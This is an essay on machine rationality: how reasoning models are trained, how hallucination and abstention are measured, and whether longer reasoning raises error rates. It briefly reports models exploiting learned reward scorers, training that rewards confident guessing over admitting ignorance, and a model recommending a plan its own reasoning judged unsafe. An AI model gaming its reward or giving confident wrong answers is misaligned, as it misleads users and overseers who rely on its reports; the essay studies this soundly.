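# Whether intelligent machines will be rational, and whether reasoning makes language models less reliable

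## How reasoning models work and how their failures are counted

Intelligence, as test scores measure it, is the ability to solve problems, whereas rationality means holding beliefs with a confidence that suits the evidence (epistemic rationality) and choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given those beliefs (instrumental rationality). A brilliant chess player can be bad at judging the odds of a business venture, and some researchers argue that machines may also be intelligent without being rational. The argument has mattered in practice since 2024, because AI companies now sell *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

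The debate tends to mix up three claims. The first is the general claim that high intelligence does not guarantee rationality. The second is that teaching a language model to reason, or having it reason for longer, can make some kinds of failure more frequent. The third is that self-review, in which a model checks and revises its own answer without outside feedback, may do more harm than good.

None of these claims implies the others. A model's beliefs could contradict one another even if every extra minute of reasoning improved its answers. Reasoning could raise the number of wrong answers for a reason with little bearing on rationality, such as a scoring rule that gives no credit for "I don't know". Self-review could make the answers worse for a model that benefits from a longer first attempt. The claims about reasoning and self-review are also only about what can happen, so a single well-documented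 case is enough to establish them, but not to show that it usually happens.

### From the next word to the chain of thought

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Because of this randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

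The probabilities first come from pretraining, in which the developer has the model predict the next word in huge amounts of text and adjusts its parameters when the prediction is off. OpenAI noted in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. A large model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but it may complete a sentence about an obscure person's birthday with a fluent, specific and wrong date because there is no pattern to predict it from.

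A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked for 17 times 24 can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, then predict the sum from text that includes both figures. Without those steps, it would have to produce 408 immediately. Each extra token also requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain applies more computation to the question. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the technique dates from 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems after seeing worked examples or simply being asked to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to write chains of thought automatically.

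There are good reasons to doubt that the chain records how the model reached its answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on corrupted chains that had little to do with the problem, and these models did about as well as models trained on correct ones. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps, and another in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer. Much of this work used small or openly available models, and the leading companies do not publish their models' raw chains, so outsiders can't tell how far the findings apply to those companies' models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told the magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. Failures can be counted without settling this dispute, because a final answer is right or wrong whatever the chain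 means.

### How reasoning training works

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave a full account of one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a pretrained model and a template in which the reasoning went between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model wrote 16 separate outputs for each question. A program then scored each output by fixed rules, which covered the answer and the format but not the quality of the reasoning. It compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known one, and ran the code for a programming problem against a set of tests. It also gave a further reward to outputs that followed the template.

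The training algorithm next turned the 16 rewards into relative scores:

relative score = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that all 16 outputs follow the template and 4 of them are right. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring outputs more probable and those in low-scoring outputs less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model. If all 16 outputs are right, or all are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. An output that declines to answer gets the same 0 as a wrong one, which is why many researchers suspect that this kind of training encourages guessing.

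DeepSeek repeated the cycle for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and they contained more checking. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common, and an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through an algebra problem to recheck its steps. This checking happens inside a single chain, before the model has produced an answer. In most experiments on self-review, researchers ask the model to re-examine a finished answer.

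The model from this run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the version meant for users, DeepSeek added several more stages, including training on ordinary conversations and a further round in which other neural networks scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. It did not use such networks to score maths and code, because it had seen that models find ways to exploit them during training. It also trained smaller models to imitate the large one, and many experiments on reasoning use these smaller models. Because released reasoning models go through several kinds of training, when two of them differ in how often they fail, we can't tell from the difference alone which kind is responsible.

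Rewarding answers that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a frequent choice for training language models. It spread because it needs no human graders and because the gains in mathematics and programming were so large. Those gains have continued. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

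This is very strong evidence of problem-solving ability but much weaker evidence of reliability, because a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt, however many there are, and most questions people ask a language model have no such checker.

### Thinking length

Thinking length is the amount of text a model writes in its chain of thought. Test-time compute is a wider term that also covers having a model answer the same question several times and combining the results. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the mathematics contest from 77.9% to 86.7%.

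In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) studied 14 reasoning models and used three methods to lengthen their chains of reasoning. Some models have a setting for reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. Others accept a budget, which is a target number of tokens. For the openly available models with neither control, the researchers appended the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop and let it continue. This last method pushes a model past the point where it would have stopped, so a bad result from it may not apply to a model that stops on its own.

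Experiments of this sort are necessary because a plain comparison of long chains with short ones can mislead. If hard questions draw longer chains, then long chains will go with wrong answers even where the extra text helps. (In the models that Stechly and colleagues trained, length turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty, so the size of this problem probably varies from model to model.)

### Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals

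When a question has one correct answer, a model can get it right, get it wrong, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Wei and colleagues (2024) used these three categories in SimpleQA, a widely used test of short factual questions that they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This grader seems dependable, since the researchers read 300 responses themselves and disagreed with it on two.

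Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right, the error rate is the share it gets wrong, and the abstention rate is the share it declines to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks report accuracy alone and grade an abstention as a wrong answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show how the remaining questions divide between errors and abstentions. In an invented example with 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, while model B gets 68 right and 30 wrong and declines 2.

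| Measure | How to calculate it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 68% |
| Abstention rate | declined ÷ all questions | 30% | 2% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong share of answers given | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 14% | 31% |
| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 25% | 94% |
| Net score | right − wrong | 50 | 38 |

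B is the more accurate model, but it gives three times as many wrong answers. Real models can differ in this way too. OpenAI reported that one of its reasoning models answered 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while another answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

B attempts 28 more questions than A, and gets 8 more right and 20 more wrong. B is better if a wrong answer does less than 0.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and otherwise A is better. B would be the better partner in a pub quiz, for example, but most people would want A for drug doses.

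Three of the table's rows appear in the literature as "hallucination rate" or a similar name. A hallucination is a false or invented statement presented as fact. In tests of short factual answers, researchers usually count the wrong answers, but they divide that count by different totals. Zhao and colleagues divide by all questions, which gives 10% for A and 30% for B. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses the same formula for its hallucination rate but cautions that it does not capture every type of hallucination. It also reports wrong answers as a share of answers given, which is 14% for A and 31% for B. Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, divides by all questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially, which gives 25% for A and 94% for B.

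This last choice is sensible because a model with more knowledge will make fewer errors overall even if it never declines a question. Dividing by only the questions it did not answer correctly shows how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. But the figure is easy to misread. If model C gives 95 right answers and 4 wrong ones and declines 1 question, its hallucination rate is 80%, over three times A's, although it gives fewer than half as many wrong answers. It therefore helps that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, treats accuracy, hallucination rate and a score that penalizes wrong guesses as separate measures.

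Some experiments use questions that a model should decline, for instance because the documents supplied with the question do not contain the answer. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the hallucination rate is how often a model answers when it should have declined, and "accuracy" includes correct refusals, so a model can score 100% without stating any facts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a similar rate but also measures the opposite fault, declining questions that the model has already shown it can answer. The second measure is needed because a model that declined every question would never hallucinate. Neither measure can be calculated for A and B, because the totals do not show which questions should have been declined.

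Such counts don't measure calibration or consistency from run to run. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Consistency is a separate property. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of the company's researchers, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. If it had given the same wrong date three times, its error rate would have been the same, but its failures would have been more predictable. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variation between runs, and this share can rise even as the model becomes more accurate.

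### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can establish that a model could fail in a particular way, for example because a scoring rule favours guessing, but they cannot establish how large the effect is in a working model. Tests from psychology and economics check whether a model's choices and stated beliefs contradict one another, which is the closest thing to a direct test of rationality. To measure the effect of longer reasoning, researchers keep the model fixed and change only how long it reasons. Training experiments compare one model before and after reasoning training, or compare copies of it trained with different rewards, and are the best way to find out whether the training itself causes failures. In studies of self-review, the useful figures are how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Researchers also ask a model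 the same question many times to separate mistakes that recur from those that vary between attempts. Records of released models cover the systems people actually use and are the only evidence on the newest ones. However, these models differ in size, data and training all at once, so the records are better at showing how often models fail than why.

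## What rationality requires beyond intelligence

Researchers need a standard of consistency to test whether a model's beliefs or choices contradict one another. They usually use probability theory for beliefs and expected utility theory for choices. Problem-solving ability is not part of either theory, so whether intelligence leads to rationality is a separate question. Psychologists have studied this question in people, and AI researchers have argued about it for machines.

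### Standards for belief

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The probability axioms require that no credence is below 0 and that a certain truth gets 1. They also require that, when A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" equals the credence in A plus the credence in B. So an agent's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

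The best-known argument for obeying these rules concerns betting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to Frank Ramsey. The philosopher Alan Hájek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain, and will pay up to 0.60 for a bet on either that returns 1 if it wins. A bookmaker sells the agent both bets for 1.20. Exactly one will win, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.20. If the credences are instead 0.4 and 0.4, and the agent also sells bets at those prices, the bookmaker can buy both for 0.80 and collect 1, so the agent again loses 0.20.

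*On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that an agent's credences fix the prices it should accept. The second is that credences that violate the axioms expose the agent to a Dutch book. The third is that credences are irrational if they oblige an agent to take a dominated option, one that does worse than some alternative however things turn out. The second premise is a mathematical theorem, so critics have to attack one of the others.

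The objection in that title is to the link between credences and prices. Before paying 0.60 for the bet on rain, the agent might calculate its expected gain. It assigns 0.6 to rain, which would earn it 0.40, and 0.6 to no rain, which would lose it 0.60. Its expected gain is therefore 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −0.12, so it should refuse. By the same calculation, it should pay at most 0.50 for each bet. Two bets at 0.50 cost exactly the 1 that they return, so an incoherent agent that calculates this way avoids a guaranteed loss.

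Incoherent credences can also be criticized as inaccurate, without appealing to bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, the ideal credences would have been 1 and 0, so the agent's squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have had a total error of 0.50. The totals are the same if it stays dry, so the agent would have been more accurate with 0.5 and 0.5 in either case. Accuracy seems a better reason than betting losses to want coherent beliefs from a language model, since most people consult one for information.

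Coherence is still a weak requirement. An agent that assigns 0.99 to the Earth being flat and 0.01 to all other shapes combined satisfies the probability axioms. Epistemic rationality also requires beliefs to follow the evidence. The standard rule for this is conditionalization, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes as a norm about how an agent should plan to update. When the agent learns something new, its credence in a claim should become the credence it previously had in that claim on the supposition that the new information was true.

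People often misjudge how much new evidence should change their beliefs. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, give the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects the virus but also comes out positive for 5% of uninfected people. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person with a positive result has the virus, people most often answer 95%. But among 1,000 people, the one infected person and about 50 uninfected people will test positive, so the right answer is about 1 in 51, or 2%.

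An agent that plans to update in some other way is again open to a Dutch book, this time one that unfolds over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case with a sure loss of two cents. To turn it into a story about weather, suppose the agent gives 0.2 to the barometer falling and 0.5 to a storm if it falls, but will jump to 0.6 for a storm once it sees the barometer fall. The bookmaker then does the following:

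- sells the agent, for 0.02, a bet that returns 0.10 if the barometer falls;
- buys from the agent, for 0.50, a bet that returns 1 if there is a storm, with the money back if the barometer does not fall;
- waits, and if the barometer falls, sells the agent a bet on a storm for 0.60.

If the barometer stays up, the agent loses 0.02. If the barometer falls, the agent gains 0.08 on the barometer bet but loses 0.10 on the storm bets, because it sold one for 0.50 and bought an identical one for 0.60. This leaves it with a net loss of 0.02 whether or not the storm comes.

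### Standards for choice

An instrumentally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a model's user, a wrong answer is worth −3, and "I don't know" is worth 0. If the model is 60% sure of its answer, the expected value of answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. It should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A badly calibrated model will misjudge when to answer even if its arithmetic is perfect.

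A rational agent's preferences have to be transitive. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. An agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a cherry to a banana and an apple to a cherry can be made to pay for nothing, in what philosophers call a money pump. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a penny to swap it for the banana, another to swap the banana for the cherry and a third to get the apple back.

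### Stanovich's case that intelligence tests leave rationality out

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued for decades that intelligent people can still fall short of these standards. He coined the word "dysrationalia", modeled on "dyslexia", and defined it in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* as the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

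Keith Stanovich's theory divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind, as he calls it in *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind does slow, deliberate reasoning, and intelligence tests measure how well it works. The reflective mind determines whether a person uses this reasoning, for example by noticing that a first answer needs checking.

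His favourite illustration comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, though they almost certainly knew enough algebra to solve it.

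The theory predicts that scores on tests of rational thinking will correlate only weakly with intelligence. Stanovich and West put the correlation for tasks in probabilistic and scientific reasoning at 0.20 to 0.35. Stanovich's research group later built a long battery of such tasks, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking. *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* (2017), a reader's summary of the book about the battery, gives much higher correlations. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people and used a statistical model to remove measurement error.

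| What the researchers compared with intelligence | Correlation | Variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reasoning tasks (Stanovich and West) | 0.20–0.35 | 4–12% |
| Short form of the battery | 0.50 | 25% |
| Full battery | 0.69 | 48% |
| What three rationality tasks had in common (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 29% |

Some of the spread in these correlations comes from how the studies were done. Correlations are lower when a study uses a single short task, which is a noisy measure, or tests university students, who resemble one another in intelligence. Stanovich and West found that classic biases such as anchoring were quite independent of intelligence when each person saw only one version of a problem. People who see both versions can work out what the experimenter is testing, and more intelligent people are better at this.

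A few failings seem almost unrelated to intelligence. One is myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own opinions. Stanovich told Big Think that the bias blind spot is another, though he limited the claim to university samples.

Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh is the sharpest critic of the idea that rationality is separate from intelligence. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes his study of 1,570 twins. Bates found that a single general ability explained scores on both ordinary intelligence tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test, and that adding a separate rationality factor did not improve the explanation. On this view, the bat-and-ball problem is a good test of intelligence but does not measure a separate trait of rationality.

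But Bates measured rationality with only that one short test, so the data couldn't show whether different kinds of rational thinking have something in common beyond intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues used three tasks, and found that scores on them were still correlated after accounting for intelligence. *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011) also found that the test predicts susceptibility to biases better than measures of cognitive ability do.

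Stanovich's critics have a better point about the size of the gap. *Notes on the Rationality Quotient* points out that a correlation of 0.69 is far from the independence his earlier work suggested. Stanovich answers that reading comprehension correlates with IQ at 0.6 to 0.7, and nobody thinks this makes dyslexia a useless idea.

Rationality is also probably not a single ability. Burgoyne and colleagues gave their subjects a fourth task, similar to the virus problem, and the people who did better on everything else did worse on it. The researchers left this task out of their model, and what remained mostly reflected skill with probabilities.

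Intelligence and rationality overlap a good deal in people without being the same thing, but the overlap may differ in machines. Burgoyne and colleagues found that the ability to control one's attention explained part of the link between reasoning ability and rationality, and there's no particular reason to expect language models to have the same combinations of strengths as people. The distinction between being able to reason and being inclined to do so when it matters still applies to models. A model that correctly answers a test question that is obviously about base rates may still ignore base rates when a user describes a rash.

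### Whether capable agents are pushed towards coherence

Many AI safety researchers have expected the gap to close as machines improve, because incoherent agents waste resources and a capable agent (or whoever trains it) will notice the waste and remove it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that if a very capable machine still went in circles because avoiding them was too hard to compute, it would look coherent to human observers. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed nearly the reverse, that smarter entities are less coherent.

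The argument usually rests on a set of mathematical results, the best known of which is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem. According to the theorem, an agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences are transitive and complete and meet two further conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't cover what happens to an agent that breaks the conditions. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that every agent that can't be described as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

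An agent with incomplete preferences might be unable to rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, even if the Paris job paid 5,000 euros more. It could therefore swap the better-paid Paris job for Rome, then swap Rome for the worse-paid Paris job, and end up 5,000 euros worse off. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up, even though no single utility scale describes its preferences.

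A second weakness is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if utility can attach to entire histories of the world. This includes the behaviour of the fruit trader, who might simply enjoy trading. The conclusion that an agent maximizes expected utility therefore rules out any behaviour only if we add some limit on what the agent could plausibly want.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that agents are under pressure to become coherent, which Grace (2021) defends in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. An agent with cyclic preferences has something to gain from fixing them if it meets people who will exploit them and would lose more to those people than it would by fixing the preferences. That seems right to me as far as it goes, but the strength of the pressure depends on what the agent's training and surroundings penalize.

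Training pushes language models toward rationality unevenly. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* points out that nothing in pretraining directly promotes rationality, so a model that reasons well is reproducing something it has seen and may stop doing so. Reasoning training partly changes this. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so a program that checks both will penalize at least one, and training for accuracy also trains for consistency. But this works only for questions with a known answer, so an answer checker can't catch a model contradicting itself about next year's elections or a user's career.

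Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, makes the stronger claim that incoherence follows from the way language models produce text. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 when asked about B and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". These figures obey the axioms of probability. But a program that always picks the likelier word will answer "no", "no" and "yes", which cannot all be correct. If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, it gives the same contradictory answers 29% of the time. Goldstein extends the argument to stated probabilities and to choices, and concludes that models are open to Dutch books and money pumps.

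The title is stronger than the argument supports. Goldstein assumes that a rational model would be uncertain which probability to state or which option to prefer, but a model that almost always states the same probability avoids most of the problem. The results also apply mainly to questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so it can keep later answers consistent with them. Goldstein accepts this, and suggests that a single conversation may be a better candidate for an agent than the underlying model.

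### When an apparent bias is the best use of limited computation

No finite machine could be perfectly coherent. A brute-force check of whether 300 yes-or-no beliefs are consistent would run through 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people "satisfice", taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one.

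Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey several later versions of this idea. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality" requires the best results that a given machine can achieve in the time it has. Other researchers define a rational decision as the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the computation needed to reach it. Such views are often called resource rationality.

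Thinking then becomes another action whose benefit must be weighed against the time and computation it takes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a model is 90% sure of its answer. If another page of reasoning would raise its chance of being right to 92%, the page adds 0.02 in expected value, and the model should write it only if the time and computation are worth less than that. By the same logic, someone who answers "10 pence" to a stranger's survey question may be putting in exactly as much effort as the question deserves.

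Some behaviour that looks irrational at a single step produces better results in the long run. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give the example of reinforcement learning, in which an agent sometimes takes a random action instead of the best one it has found so far, because otherwise it would never find a better one.

With this approach, a theorist who can freely choose how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking can make almost any mistake look optimal. The approach needs an independent measure of that time and effort, and it should predict that errors shrink when the stakes rise or thinking gets easier. Language models are unusually good subjects for testing this because researchers can count the tokens they use. If a model uses more tokens and gives worse answers, limited computation can't explain the decline.

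### When to call a model irrational at all

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break the norms of rationality, which apply to people, while a toaster is *arational* because those norms don't apply to it.

For Hofweber and colleagues, whether the norms of coherence apply to a language model depends on whether it has beliefs. A belief, unlike a daydream, is defective if it is false. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states to help predict text, and a false picture of the world that predicted text well would fully serve that purpose. So even if a pretrained model represents the world, its representations are not beliefs. Further training that rewards truthfulness can make truth the goal of those representations, and the norms would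 then apply. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, so it would seem to have a similar effect, at least for the subjects it covers.

Goldstein is unconvinced because beliefs combine with desires to produce action, whereas on his account a model's internal states produce words only through the words' probabilities.

Social scientists who study other cultures have long had to ask how to understand strange behaviour, and whether it is ever appropriate to regard it as irrational. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) argue that the pragmatic, pluralist methods these scholars developed can help us understand language models and decide when their behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms.

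We could say that the chatbot that gave three different dates for one person's birthday held contradictory beliefs. We could also say that it had no information about the date and that a program drew three samples from a range of plausible dates. The second description explains more, and it lets us predict that the dates will keep changing. Talk of beliefs and reasons seems more useful when a model concludes in its chain of thought that a plan is unsafe and then recommends the plan, because the fault is in how one step relates to the next.

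Ben Recht, a computer scientist, doubts that the formal standards suit language models. In *The Rationality of the Language Machines* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), he argues that mathematical rationality requires unambiguous language, and that ordinary language is always ambiguous. This is a fair warning about conversation and advice, but experimenters can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a number or a choice between fixed options. They can then compare the answers with the standards whether or not the model has beliefs, though the results may not hold for open-ended conversation.

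### What rationality leaves open, and what it would look like

None of these standards determines what an agent should want. The formula for expected utility takes the agent's utilities as an input. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences, but it does not favour one goal over another. A doctor and a poisoner may have the same well-founded beliefs about arsenic, equally consistent preferences and equal skill in acting on them, even though their goals differ.

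*Notes on the Rationality Quotient* calls this the thin sense of rationality, and contrasts it with a broad sense that also depends on whether the goals are foolish. Stanovich's battery tests only the thin sense, to avoid unsolved philosophical problems. A language model could likewise become more rational without becoming better intentioned, and if its goals were harmful it would pursue them more effectively.

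In the thin sense, a rational language model would do five things, and researchers can look for each of them in its outputs:

- It knows when to decline. A model with a 60% chance of being right answers if an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and declines if an error does three times as much.
- It stays consistent. Its probabilities for rival outcomes add up to 1, its answers to "Is this true?" and "Is this false?" agree, and neither a change of wording nor a second run alters its conclusion.
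- It updates properly. New evidence moves it as far as the evidence warrants. A user who merely asks "Are you sure?" has supplied very little, so a well-supported answer should usually stand.
- It stops thinking when more thought does not pay. It spends little on easy questions, more on hard ones where the extra work helps, and nothing further on questions it has no means of answering.
- It acts on its own conclusions. If its reasoning ends in one answer, it does not give another. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement *akrasia*, and Sullivan-Bissett (2025) asks whether it could ever be rational. It might be for a person whose judgement is worse than their instincts, and a model whose written reasoning is unreliable could be in the same position.

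## Theoretical reasons why more reasoning could produce more errors

There are four main arguments that more reasoning could produce more wrong answers. The first is that reasoning training may teach a model to guess, because the usual scoring rule gives no credit for declining to answer. The other three are about longer chains of thought, which can't supply a fact the model never learned, contain more steps that can go wrong, and may build later steps on earlier mistakes. How much these arguments matter depends on how well their assumptions fit real models.

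### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns 0. A model should therefore guess whenever p is above zero, even if it has a 364 in 365 chance of getting someone's birthday wrong. OpenAI made this argument in 2025. A perfectly rational test-taker would do the same, so the argument doesn't depend on any flaw in the model.

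Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for declining to answer. Its grader, a language model, scores answers out of 10. An unhelpful refusal may get 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some invented facts gets 5 or 6.

The argument works only if these scores shape how models behave. They could do so if developers choose between versions of a model by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem by having models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that took off a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the more reliable version.

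The reward in reasoning training could also directly discourage models from declining to answer. DeepSeek's method, for example, makes declining less likely whenever some of the model's other attempts at the question are right. If none is right, the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training will therefore produce more wrong answers on questions the model can never answer only if the habit of answering spreads from questions it can sometimes answer. That is plausible, but this argument doesn't establish it.

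The remedy is to take off points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points, then

expected score from answering = p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for declining, only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). To make answering pay only above some chosen level of confidence t, we set L ÷ (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, as in the earlier example, then t = 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (OpenAI's 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) On average, a model gains 0.2 points by answering when it is 80% sure and loses 0.2 when it is 70% sure.

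| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure | Expected score if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. This helps only if the model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In February 2026 they tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. At the two highest thresholds in the table, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

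A reasoning model can still learn to decline questions despite the incentive to guess. When Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions without a scoring rule, it declined 63% of them and got 21% wrong. When they told it that errors carried no penalty, it declined 1.5% and got 77% wrong, while its accuracy rose only from 16% to 22%. Since instructions alone changed how often the model guessed, a high error rate need not come from the reasoning itself.

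If incentives are the main cause, reasoning training with the usual reward should turn many refusals into wrong answers and change accuracy much less. The effect should shrink or reverse when the reward penalizes errors. Researchers have tested this by training models with different rewards.

### Why thinking can't supply a missing fact

If a model never learned someone's birthday, thinking for longer won't reveal it. Zhao and colleagues proved a version of this for "arbitrary facts". They call a fact arbitrary if, without specific evidence, every candidate answer is equally likely and no other fact gives a clue. The theorem covers any procedure that queries a fixed model any number of times and combines the replies. This includes long chains of thought and repeated sampling, but not web search or further training.

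The theorem uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning a birthday removes about 8.5 bits of uncertainty, because there are 365 possible dates and log₂ 365 is about 8.5. The text that the model writes can reflect the true date only through what training left in the model, and the final answer can reflect it only through that text. Information about the date can get lost along the way, but the model can't add any:

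information in the final answer ≤ information in all the text the model wrote ≤ information in the trained model

A standard result called Fano's inequality converts this into a minimum failure rate. If there are m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1) ÷ log₂ m

A model asked for a person's birthday has at least an 88% chance of failure if it has no information about the date, and at least a 41% chance if it has 4 bits, however long it reasons. These are loose lower bounds, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time.

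Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts of this kind a model lacks by using the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. That share indicates how often a new question will be about a fact that doesn't appear there at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

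The theorem limits accuracy, but it doesn't imply that thinking longer produces more wrong answers, because a model can always decline. The number of wrong answers also depends on how often the model answers:

error rate = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are wrong

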